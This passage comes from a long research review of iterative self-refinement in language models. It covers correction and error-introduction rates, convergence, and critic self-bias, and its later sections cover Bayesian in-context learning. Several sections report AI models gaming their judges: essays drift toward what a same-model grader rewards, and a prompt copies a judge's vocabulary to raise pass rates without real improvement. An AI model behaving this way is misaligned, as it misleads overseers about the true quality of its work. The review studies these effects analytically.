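
Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers and Upp is the level that accuracy approaches. The last term is the remaining distance to Upp, and each round multiplies that distance by α.

Both Upp and α come from two measured quantities. The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer is still right after a round. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. In terms of the correction rate *c* and the error-introduction rate *e*, CS is *c* and CL is 1 − *e*. Therefore

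Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS) = c / (c + e), and α = CL − CS = 1 − c − e.

This is the two-state Markov chain written in different symbols. With *c* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.1, Upp is 75% and α is 0.6. If accuracy starts at 20%, after three rounds it is 75 − 0.6³ × 55, or about 63%, as in the earlier table.

α also measures how much the draft matters, because it is the difference between the chance of a right answer after a right draft and the chance after a wrong one. If α were zero, the draft would have no influence and one round would bring accuracy to its final level. At α = 0.9, about 35% of the original distance from that level remains after ten rounds.

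Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen-Max and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its forecasts were close. They used eight datasets, including school maths, programming, general knowledge and common sense, and sampled five answers per question to reduce noise. Llama3-8B had a lower α than Qwen2.5-7B and settled faster, as the formula predicts.

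In another test, the researchers used the answer key to keep right answers from changing. This sets *e* to zero, so Upp becomes 100%, and accuracy did climb toward 100%. With *c* = 0.3, for example, a loop that starts at 20% would reach about 87% in five rounds. This doesn't require the model to be good at checking, because the answer key is used to decide which answers to keep and which to retry.

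Yang and colleagues supplied Llama3-8B's first answers in two ways, and the model reached the same final accuracy from every starting point. For multiple-choice questions, they assigned the right option a chosen initial probability and divided the rest equally among the wrong options. For longer answers, they collected right and wrong samples from the model and mixed them in the required proportion. If the model had produced no wrong answer, they made one by cutting a right answer short.

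Convergence from every starting answer is equally consistent with the view that chains return to the prior. The two views differ in how accurate they predict the shared end point will be. It should be as accurate as a single fresh answer if the loop returns to the default answer distribution, and more accurate if checking works.

Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from that of its own first answers toward the predicted level. This supports the checking view, but a loop could also produce the rise by amplifying whichever answer the model already gives most often, as a chain of maximising learners can. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, for example, such a loop might raise that share to 95% without any checking. To tell the two processes apart, researchers need questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

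### The condition for improvement

A model can lose accuracy even when it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. If *c* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.1 again, and 800 of 1,000 answers are right at the start, the first round spoils 80 right answers and corrects 60 of the 200 wrong ones, which leaves 780 right. Further rounds lower the number toward 750.

For accuracy to rise, the repairs have to outnumber the losses, so (1 − Acc)*c* must exceed Acc × *e*. Dividing both sides by *e* and by 1 − Acc gives

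c / e > Acc / (1 − Acc).

This is the same as requiring the long-run accuracy, *c*/(*c* + *e*), to be higher than the present accuracy. In 2026 Liu and Meng proposed the inequality in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* as a rule for when to run another round, and Reitich derived it independently. At 80% accuracy, *c*/*e* must be above 4, but in this example it is only 3.

| Accuracy before the round | Ratio of *c* to *e* needed to improve | Highest *e* that perfect correction could offset |
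|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The last column gives the error-introduction rate at which a model that repaired all its mistakes would only break even. A good model starts with few wrong answers to repair and many right ones it could spoil, so its score improves only if it introduces errors at a very low rate. Reitich illustrates this with the 2023 experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, in which one round of unaided review reduced GPT-4's score on school maths problems from 191 out of 200 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round repaired between zero and nine of them and spoiled between eight and 17 right ones. The published totals don't give the exact numbers, so GPT-4 may have corrected every mistake it had made.

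Complete counts are available for Zhang's yes-or-no reading questions. The large Llama model that lost accuracy on them had a *c*-to-*e* ratio of 6.4, below the 8.4 it needed to break even. OLMo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers, 21%, but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones. Its ratio was about 14.5, above the roughly 6 it needed, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

The same inequality distinguishes the two views. If a loop starts from the model's own answers and returns to the default answer distribution, its ratio is exactly at the break-even point. If the ratio is higher, revision reaches right answers more often than fresh attempts do. If it is lower, revision makes the answers worse, which a simple return to the default would not do.

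In Wan and colleagues' experiments on the Game of 24, one round of *Self-Refine* corrected about 85% of o3-mini's wrong answers and spoiled about 13% of its right ones. Accuracy was 86.7% both before and after. The high correction rate alone could have wrongly suggested a large gain. Other models often lose accuracy, as four of the seven that Liu and Meng tested did.

### Problems that single attempts missed

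Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, ran a self-refinement loop on questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the outputs of a model with about 600 billion. They tested it on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. The model failed nine of these problems even by majority vote, which takes the most common answer from 128 separate attempts.

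In each round the model checked its current solution, wrote a short report with a verdict, and then wrote a new solution with access to the report. The loop never stopped early, whatever the verdict. Liu and colleagues ran 64 independent chains on each problem, for 80 rounds in the longest case they describe, and took a vote among the answers from the last ten rounds of every chain. The vote gave the correct answer on five of the nine problems.

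| Problem | Right in single attempts | Right in the last ten rounds | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | right |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | right |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | right |
| Smallest sum of distances in a pentagon | 0.0% | 25.2% | right |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | right |
| Function with two equal minima | 3.8% | 6.3% | wrong |
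| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | wrong |
| Sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0.0% | wrong |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0.0% | 0.0% | wrong |

The pentagon problem is the clearest evidence against the idea that the loop simply returns the model to its default answer distribution. The model never solved the problem in 128 single attempts, so its success rate on a single attempt was probably below about 2%. A loop that only returned to the default would have given the right answer about as rarely, but 161 of the 640 final answers were right. Each chain supplied ten of the 640 answers, so at least 17 chains must have found the right one.

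Amplifying the model's most common answer can't explain this either. A majority vote over single attempts selects that answer, and it was wrong on these nine problems. The loop used far more computation, about ten million tokens for one chain of 80 rounds, but more single attempts would only have made the vote select the same wrong answers more reliably.

Two published extracts from the pentagon chains show how checking helped. The problem asks for the smallest possible total distance from one point to the five corners. In the first extract, the model's draft gave a minimum of 38 + 21√3, or about 74.37. The model then calculated the total at another point, got about 70.07, and rejected the draft, because a minimum can't be larger than the total at any other point. One such point was enough to refute the draft, so the model didn't need to know where the true minimum was.

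But the check was inaccurate, because the true minimum is 38 + 19√3, or about 70.91, so no point can give 70.07. In the second extract, the check found a minimum of about 70.913 and wrongly concluded that no expression of the required form could match it. The next solution gave 38 + 19√3 anyway, with little justification. AIME grades only the final number, so these chains could be marked correct even though their reasoning would not be accepted as a proof.

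Liu and colleagues chose the nine problems because the model had failed them, so its score would probably improve somewhat by luck on a second measurement. But a rise from zero to 25% by luck is very unlikely. The loop also raised average accuracy on the full set of problems, which were not chosen for the model's failures, from 82.8% to 89.3% for 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025.

A prior explains the loop's result only if researchers can measure that prior separately, for example from single attempts. On the pentagon problem, the prior measured this way gave the wrong prediction. A defender of the prior view could still say that the loop converged to a prior, by defining the prior as the distribution that the model reaches after many rounds of revision. But every chain of this kind converges to its own long-run distribution, so the claim would be true whatever the loop produced.

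Liu and colleagues also tried Huang and Yang's accept-and-reject rules with the same small model. The rules had helped with strong checkers, but they did harm with this weak one, which solved only two of the nine problems. Some chains stopped after ten failed checks in a row, and others accepted a wrong solution. If a wrong solution passes one check with probability 0.6, it passes five in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a revision repairs a rejected solution only 5% of the time, a chain that starts with a wrong solution is more likely to accept it than to repair it, and has at most a 37% chance of ending with a correct one.

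### How far the two rates can be trusted

All these calculations assume that the rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this for Llama3-8B, whose rates were nearly constant, but did not publish this check for their other seven models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives a reason to expect differences between models. Its "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models make fewer shallow slips, and that their remaining mistakes are hard to correct. If so, the correction rate falls as models improve, while the condition for improvement becomes harder to meet. The correction rate could also fall within one loop if early rounds fix the shallow slips and leave the deeper errors.

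The rates also depend on what the prompt contains. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs, all of which passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when the prompt also included a text about the task written by another model, Mistral. A loop that adds new critiques and old drafts to the prompt at every round may therefore change its own error-introduction rate.

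Average rates can change even if each question's rates stay the same. In the earlier example of two groups of questions, one correctable and one not, accuracy settled at 43% instead of the 75% implied by the average correction rate of 0.3. As the loop corrects answers in the first group, a growing share of the remaining mistakes comes from the second, so the measured correction rate falls to 0.075.

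This problem is easy to overlook because average rates give the right long-run accuracy whenever the loop is already close to it. Gains and losses then balance over the whole set, whatever the mixture of questions. So if the first answers were already near the final accuracy, a close match between forecast and result is weak evidence that the rates are similar across questions. Planting the starting answers doesn't settle the matter either, since a mixture of easy and hard questions can also reach the same accuracy from every starting point.

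Reitich tested whether average rates still predict accuracy when the mix of problems changes. He estimated the rates for Mistral, which was shown Llama's solutions, on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. The average rates predicted accuracy on new problems in the same proportions to within 0.8 percentage points. When he used them to predict accuracy at each level separately, the typical error grew to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. So rates measured on one set of questions can predict accuracy poorly on a harder or easier set.

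The two-state chain also treats all wrong answers as one state, which matters when a vote decides the result. Liu and colleagues emphasise that a loop ends with a majority of right answers if *c* is greater than *e*. This threshold is useful for a problem the model almost never solves, but meeting it doesn't guarantee improvement on a problem the model usually gets right. A vote can also succeed when *c* is less than *e*, because right answers match while wrong ones often differ. On the pentagon problem, only a quarter of the final answers were right, but no single wrong answer was as common.

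This advantage depends on the kind of question. If most of the wrong answers, which made up three quarters of the total, had been 62, the answer that both published extracts began with, the vote would have failed even with the same correction and error-introduction rates. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so voting would almost always give the wrong answer if the loop were right only a quarter of the time.

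## The view that loops drift toward what the model's own critic prefers

When Liu and colleagues added accept-and-reject rules to a loop with a small model, some chains accepted wrong solutions because the model's own checks had passed them. If a loop keeps a rewrite only when the model, acting as critic, scores it higher, such mistakes don't average out, because the loop keeps drafts that the critic overrates and discards those it underrates. Over many rounds, it selects for text that the critic scores highly. On this view, the loop may end at an answer that is neither the model's default nor the truth.

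### How a critic can decide the end point

Suppose that in a single attempt at a question, a model is right 60% of the time, gives the wrong answer X 30% of the time and gives another wrong answer, Y, 10% of the time. In each round of the loop, it writes a fresh answer, which replaces the current one only if the critic scores it higher. After ten rounds the model has written eleven answers, and the loop has kept the one the critic scored highest. If the critic scores Y above the other answers, the loop ends at Y if Y appears at least once, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%.

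| Critic's order of preference | Right after ten rounds | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accepts at random) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Right, X, Y | nearly 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| X, right, Y | 2% | 98% | almost 0% |
| Y, X, right | 0.4% | 31% | 69% |

The writer is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the critic. But the critic can only choose among answers the writer produces. An answer with a default probability of one in 1,000 would appear in only about 1% of these loops. A real loop may produce such answers more often, because the writer revises the draft it has kept and reads the critic's comments.

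*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a critic that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the drafts correctly. Scoring errors matter when they differ from draft to draft, and they needn't reflect the critic's taste. Suppose every draft deserves 5 out of 10 and the critic gives it 4, 5 or 6 at random. The best score among eleven drafts is 6 about 99% of the time. The score has risen by almost a point while quality has stayed the same, so self-bias has grown from zero to nearly one.

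### Ten rounds of translation, writing and maths

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, were the first to test this view systematically. They studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. In each of ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its text and rewrote it, and the researchers kept the rewrite only if the model scored it higher. The model received only the latest text and feedback.

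All six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages (Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo) into English. Results for two other tasks cover GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. In one, the model had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and a program checked whether they were present. In the other, it had to solve 100 maths problems, and its answers were checked against an answer key. The model scored its own translations by taking off one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25. BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human one, stood in for the true score.

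Xu and colleagues used two statistics. If *x* is the model's score for a text minus its true score, self-bias is the average of *x* over all the texts. The other statistic, distance skewness, measures how lopsided these errors are around zero:

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|,

where both sums run over all pairs of texts. It is 0 if overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 if the model overrates every text by the same amount. It can pick up a pattern that the average hides. A model that overrates one text by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 has a self-bias of zero but a distance skewness of one third.

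In translation, average self-bias grew over the rounds for all six models. BLEURT only approximates human judgment, so a graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before the first round and after the tenth.

| Model | Round | Human score | Model's own score | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | −15.0 | −6.92 | 8.06 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | −15.1 | −0.52 | 14.6 |
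| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | −22.2 | −2.61 | 19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | −21.9 | −0.03 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 0 | −17.3 | −8.92 | 9.62 |
| Gemini | 10 | −18.3 | −0.72 | 17.6 |

GPT-4 eventually rated its translations almost perfect, although the human score had not improved. Its distance skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69. GPT-3.5's self-bias grew least, but only because the score it gave itself was already close to the maximum of zero. (Gemini's published self-bias at round 0 is about a point larger than the gap between its two average scores.) With one rater and 50 sentences, the human evaluation could have missed a small change in quality, but not one close to the six to eight points by which GPT-4 and Gemini raised their own scores.

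One Yoruba sentence says that some four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. The first rewrite changed "without diabetes" to "healthy" and "he added" to "he clarified". GPT-4 raised its score to −10, while the human lowered theirs to −12. The second rewrite used "non-diabetic rats" and "he elaborated", but it still described four rats developing diabetes instead of four-month-old mice recovering from it. GPT-4 found no errors and scored it 0, while the human scored it −11.

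### Rising self-bias and falling quality

Self-bias can grow even when the output improves or stays about the same. In the word task, GPT-3.5 included all the required words in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round. Its self-bias also rose, because its estimate of its success rose faster than its actual success. In the Yoruba translations, self-bias grew because the self-score rose while quality stayed about the same.

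The procedure itself also causes some of the growth in self-bias. A loop that accepts only higher-scoring rewrites can't lower its recorded score, so self-bias must rise unless quality keeps up. In a separate experiment by Xu and colleagues, three open models each produced up to 32 independent translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest, with no rewriting. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias was 8.75 with one translation and 20.9 with 32, so self-bias can increase without a model favoring its own text more over many rounds.

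Over the ten-round loops, translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini became more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. This makes sense if the models could judge English much better than they could read Yoruba. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), a study of self-bias in translation tests, also names limited proficiency in such languages as a plausible cause. Part of what Xu and colleagues measured may therefore be a failure to notice errors of meaning rather than a preference for the model's own work.

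To test for a preference, they took 100 translations by another system and asked the three models to rewrite them in their own style, without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but the models treated the rewritten versions as improvements. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, and all three models' self-bias increased after the rewriting. This is fairly good evidence that the critic rewards the model's own style. Someone who expects a return to the prior would also predict this, since the model tends to write in its own style anyway.

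Larger model size and accurate outside feedback both reduced self-bias, and the feedback helped more. In the Yoruba task, self-bias levelled off after the fifth round for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model but kept growing for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter ones. For outside feedback, Xu and colleagues used InstructScore, a program that compared each draft with a human translation and reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. All three models' translations then improved over five rounds. In the mouse sentence, the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, and GPT-4's final version described four-month-old mice that had once been diabetic. GPT-4 could write a good translation once the errors were pointed out, so its own criticism had been the main obstacle.

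### Essays that the judge liked more than people did

A loop can also drift toward the critic's preferences without a rule that rejects low scores, if the writer follows the critic's advice. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied such a loop using 23 college application essays by real applicants. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. For five rounds, one copy of a model graded each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators graded each version with the same instructions as the model, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series.

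GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores. Its scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. The exception was spelling and grammar, where both sets of scores kept rising. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising toward the end.

Pan, He and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay separately, without the conversation that had produced it. Those scores stayed close to the human scores, so the model overrated the essays only when it graded them within the loop. Whether the writer and judge saw the same history mattered more than how much of it they saw. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores appeared when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, whether one or three, but was no longer statistically significant when one saw three rounds and the other saw one. This counts against the simplest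 version of the critic view, in which a loop moves toward text that the model would rate highly in any setting. It also suggests a simple check, which is to have the same model score the final text in a new conversation.

The same thing can happen when a system revises its instructions instead of an answer. Wahi describes a system that found defects and explained them, and a model that judged the explanations. A prompt change that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at finding defects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes the strong general claim that an optimizer converges to the decision boundary of whatever grades it.

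### Self-preference in current models

Current models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, so it probably comes from style or content rather than the name. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the figures measure how much the judges disagreed, not which judge was right.

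A model can score its own answers harshly and still rank them above others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. *RefusalBench* (2025) also reports that Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with itself, passing 88% of its own outputs while other models passed 97% of them. GPT-4o was more lenient, passing all of its own outputs while other models passed 92%. A strict critic is not necessarily safe to use in a loop, because the loop depends on which draft scores higher, not on how high the scores are overall.

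Clear criteria don't always remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs would pass specific tests and compared their verdicts with the real test results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program of its own as one from an unrelated model, though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

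*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against these findings. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise a better answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. The researchers therefore compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two rates were almost the same. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. However, the models were older than those in Ansari and colleagues' study, and several of the larger ones still had a clear bias toward their own answers.

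Either cause can let a wrong answer through the loop. A critic from another model family might correct a bias toward the writing model's own style, but it would help much less if the question is too hard for both models.

Self-preference also bears less directly on self-refinement than it might seem, because a model comparing its draft with its own rewrite wrote both. A preference for its own work over other models' therefore doesn't favour either version. The preference matters more when the first draft came from a person or another model, as in the test with rewritten translations. A model might also reject good corrections to a draft because it wrote the draft, but Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of this. They offered four mid-tier models corrections that a program had confirmed, such as adding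 a required word. Models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts and 20.4% of corrections to drafts they had not written, a difference that could easily be chance with only 85 drafts.

These recent studies measured single judgments, so they show that self-preference persists in current models but not that it still grows from round to round. Their results may also become outdated quickly. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, found that GPT-4o's verdicts strongly shaped an agent's behaviour in May 2026, had no such effect in a repeat in June, and had a strong effect again in later June runs through another provider. Each test had five to eight repetitions, so the results are weak evidence about the cause of these changes, but they are a good reason not to rely on one measurement.

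### Anchoring on earlier scores

A critic that can see its earlier verdicts may not judge the new draft independently. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from values below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In a smaller test, neither asking the model to reason first nor telling it to disregard the note reduced the effect.

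In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found a smaller effect in yes-or-no judgments by 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier verdicts in a conversation shifted new ones about five percentage points in the same direction. Five earlier verdicts had as much influence as 50, and negative verdicts had about one and a half times as much influence as positive ones.

Both results suggest that a history of failed drafts makes a critic harsher, so a loop might reject a rewrite that deserves to pass. In the translation and essay loops, scores rose instead. Anchoring might help keep a score high once the critic has raised it, but Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only low scores, so their experiment can't show this.

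### Separating the critic's taste from the model's prior

Researchers could test whether a loop follows its critic or returns to the writer's prior by keeping the writer fixed and changing the critic. One critic would reward short, plain answers and another would reward long, formal ones. A third loop would accept rewrites at random, and the writer would also produce fresh answers for comparison. If loops return to the prior, all three should end with answers like the fresh ones. If they follow the critic, answers should become shorter with the first critic and longer with the second, much as the final answers in the first table change with the critic's order of preference.

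The critics should differ in preferences but not in knowledge, so the best design would use one model with two sets of grading instructions. InstructScore doesn't meet this condition, because it had seen a correct translation. Pan, He and colleagues always used the same model as writer and judge. Switching to another model may not change the preferences enough. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking across the eight judges, so critics from different families may all push a loop toward longer answers.

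Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, nearly ran the comparison with no critic. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into web code, then criticised and rewrote its output seven times with the image still in view. The loop accepted every rewrite. A program scored each version from 0 to 1 against the correct table. The average fell from 0.792 to 0.772 for 476 financial tables but barely changed for 272 tables from other documents. Kim then ran the loop without the critic's comments, telling the model only to improve its previous version. On the 99 financial tables that both runs completed, the score fell by the same amount, so the comments had not caused the loss.

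The critic's scores were also a poor guide to which version was best. In 37.5% to 49.1% of pairs, depending on the set of tables, it gave two different versions the same score. On the financial tables, choosing the version with the highest score gave a worse result than keeping the first version, even though the loop had produced some better ones. A critic that gives so many tied scores can hardly pull a loop toward a definite end point, so the claim that an optimizer always converges to its grader's preferences is too strong.

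A simple return to the default answer doesn't explain the loss either. Kim ran the model at temperature 0, so the first version was already close to its default answer, and the later versions were worse. Kim attributes the damage to the open-ended instruction to improve, which led the model to change parts of the table that were already correct. When Kim also instructed the model to preserve the table's structure, severe losses on the financial tables became significantly less common, but the average result was still no better than the first version.

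## Whether language models behave like the learners in that theory

In the Bayesian account of iterated learning, each learner combines a prior with the previous learner's output. A model's weights don't change during self-refinement, so any learning must come from the text in the prompt. The theory therefore applies to a loop only if the model updates on that text roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

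### Learning from a prompt

A language model that sees a few examples of a task in its prompt can often handle new cases correctly without any further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. On the Bayesian explanation, the model has met many kinds of task in training, and the examples show which one it faces now. Its prediction is an average over the possible tasks, *h*, weighted by how probable the examples make each one:

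P(next | examples) = Σ P(next | h) P(h | examples).

Coin flips make this easy to test because the right answer is known exactly. Suppose a model leans toward heads as if it had already seen ten flips, seven of them heads. Before any evidence, it gives heads a 70% probability. If it then sees two heads in ten real flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (7 + 2)/(10 + 10), or 45%.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues ran such tests on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All the models initially favoured heads. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Listing actual flips changed their predictions much more. Three flips improved the predictions noticeably, but even 100 did not make them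 fully match the coin's bias.

The researchers also switched coins halfway through a series of 100 flips, so that the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25%. Ordinary Bayesian updating reacted too slowly to match the models. A version that gave older flips less weight fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. It multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ each time a new flip arrives. If γ were 0.9, all the flips together could never count for more than ten flips at full weight. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors came mainly from poor priors and not from faulty updating.

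### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter test for data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. If a Bayesian learner imagines the next few flips and adds them to the evidence, its predictions should stay the same on average, because imagined flips add no information. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

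For example, a learner who starts with no preference and sees seven heads in ten flips predicts heads with probability 8/12, or two thirds. Imagining another head raises the prediction to 9/13, and imagining a tail lowers it to 8/13. The learner imagines a head two thirds of the time and a tail one third of the time, so the average prediction is still exactly two thirds.

The proof that a chain of learners stays at the prior depends on nearly the same fact. If a learner's data come from the prior, the posterior averaged over those data equals the prior. When a model fails the martingale test, its predictions shift, on average, in response to its own output alone. The proof does not allow for such shifts, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

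The tests covered six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, and used coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve and invented patient records. Each model saw 50 real flips and then generated more. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

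Long runs are a hard test for any approximate learner. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues kept most of their tests short for this reason, and the failures on short runs are the stronger evidence against Bayesian behaviour.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail such tests but argue that the size of the error matters more. They measured how many extra bits it would take to encode the next symbol using the model's probabilities instead of the ideal Bayesian ones. (A fair coin flip takes one bit to encode.) With two possible symbols, the excess after 256 examples was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four symbols, it was about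 twice as large. The smaller model was further off when it had to continue pairs of numbers that followed a straight line, but its error fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100.

The figures for 256 examples are weak evidence about priors, because by then the data outweigh almost any prior and most sensible methods give the same prediction. The tests with few examples are more informative, and in those the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those of a method that used only the frequencies so far. That method is a weak baseline, however, because it gives zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

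Both groups can be right because they measured different things. Chlon and colleagues scored predictions on data that the researchers supplied, while Falck and colleagues let the models read their own output, as a refinement loop does. A small error in each prediction may do little harm in the first case but build up in the second. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale idea in a setting closer to refinement, tracking how the probabilities a model gives to possible answers change as it reads its own outputs.

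*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) first checks whether a model's probability forecasts for political, economic and other events contradict each other. A model that gives a 60% probability both to an event happening and to it not happening, for example, has no single set of beliefs to compare with Bayes' rule.

### A planted preference that grew

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied iterated learning directly to language models. In their account, the learner in each generation studies examples from its predecessor, checks its hypothesis against some task or feedback, and produces examples for its successor. Unlike the sampling learners of Griffiths and Kalish, these learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis.

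Their first proposition is that if all the learners share a prior, the chain eventually concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If the checking phase rules out some hypotheses, the peak is among those that remain. The proof treats the chain as a version of expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that improves an estimate step by step until it reaches a peak. That peak may be only local, so the chain may not reach the hypothesis with the highest prior.

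Ren and colleagues connect this theory to language models in their second proposition. They argue that when a model reads examples written by a copy of itself and produces new ones, it behaves as if it first picked the most probable rule behind the examples and then wrote new examples from that rule. The argument requires many examples, because only then does one rule have nearly all the probability. With a few examples, several rules remain plausible, and a model at temperature 1 would behave more like a sampling learner.

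The first proposition is also less general than it sounds. In the earlier example with the 90% signal, a chain of maximising learners settled at 50% for each hypothesis instead of converging on the one with the higher prior. More signals per generation would not have changed this, because each learner would have copied its predecessor more reliably. Ren and colleagues recognise that too many examples slow the chain down. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of amplification than their proof is.

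The main experiment used a puzzle about objects that may switch on a light. The model received a list of which objects were present and whether the light was on, off or undetermined, then wrote a rule that labeled each object "on", "off" or "undetermined". With five objects there are 3⁵, or 243, possible rules. The model then produced new examples from its rule, and the next generation received only those. Over the generations, one rule came to have almost all the probability, and this happened faster at lower temperatures.

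To give the model a preference, the researchers renamed the fifth object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The instruction had nothing to do with the puzzle, but it made the model more likely to write "screen off" in its rule. In one test with the original name, the model had assigned "off" a probability of only 6%. The researchers varied the wording and position of the instruction to create six strengths of preference.

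The evidence against this preference was stronger in one version of the puzzle than in the other. In the first version, four objects switched on the light, so many examples showed it on, which made it harder for "screen off" to spread. In the second, only one object did so, and the probability of "screen off" rose to nearly 100% for five of the six preference strengths. Stronger preferences spread faster in both versions. A Bayesian account predicts both results.

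### Imitation, self-refinement and a true interpreter

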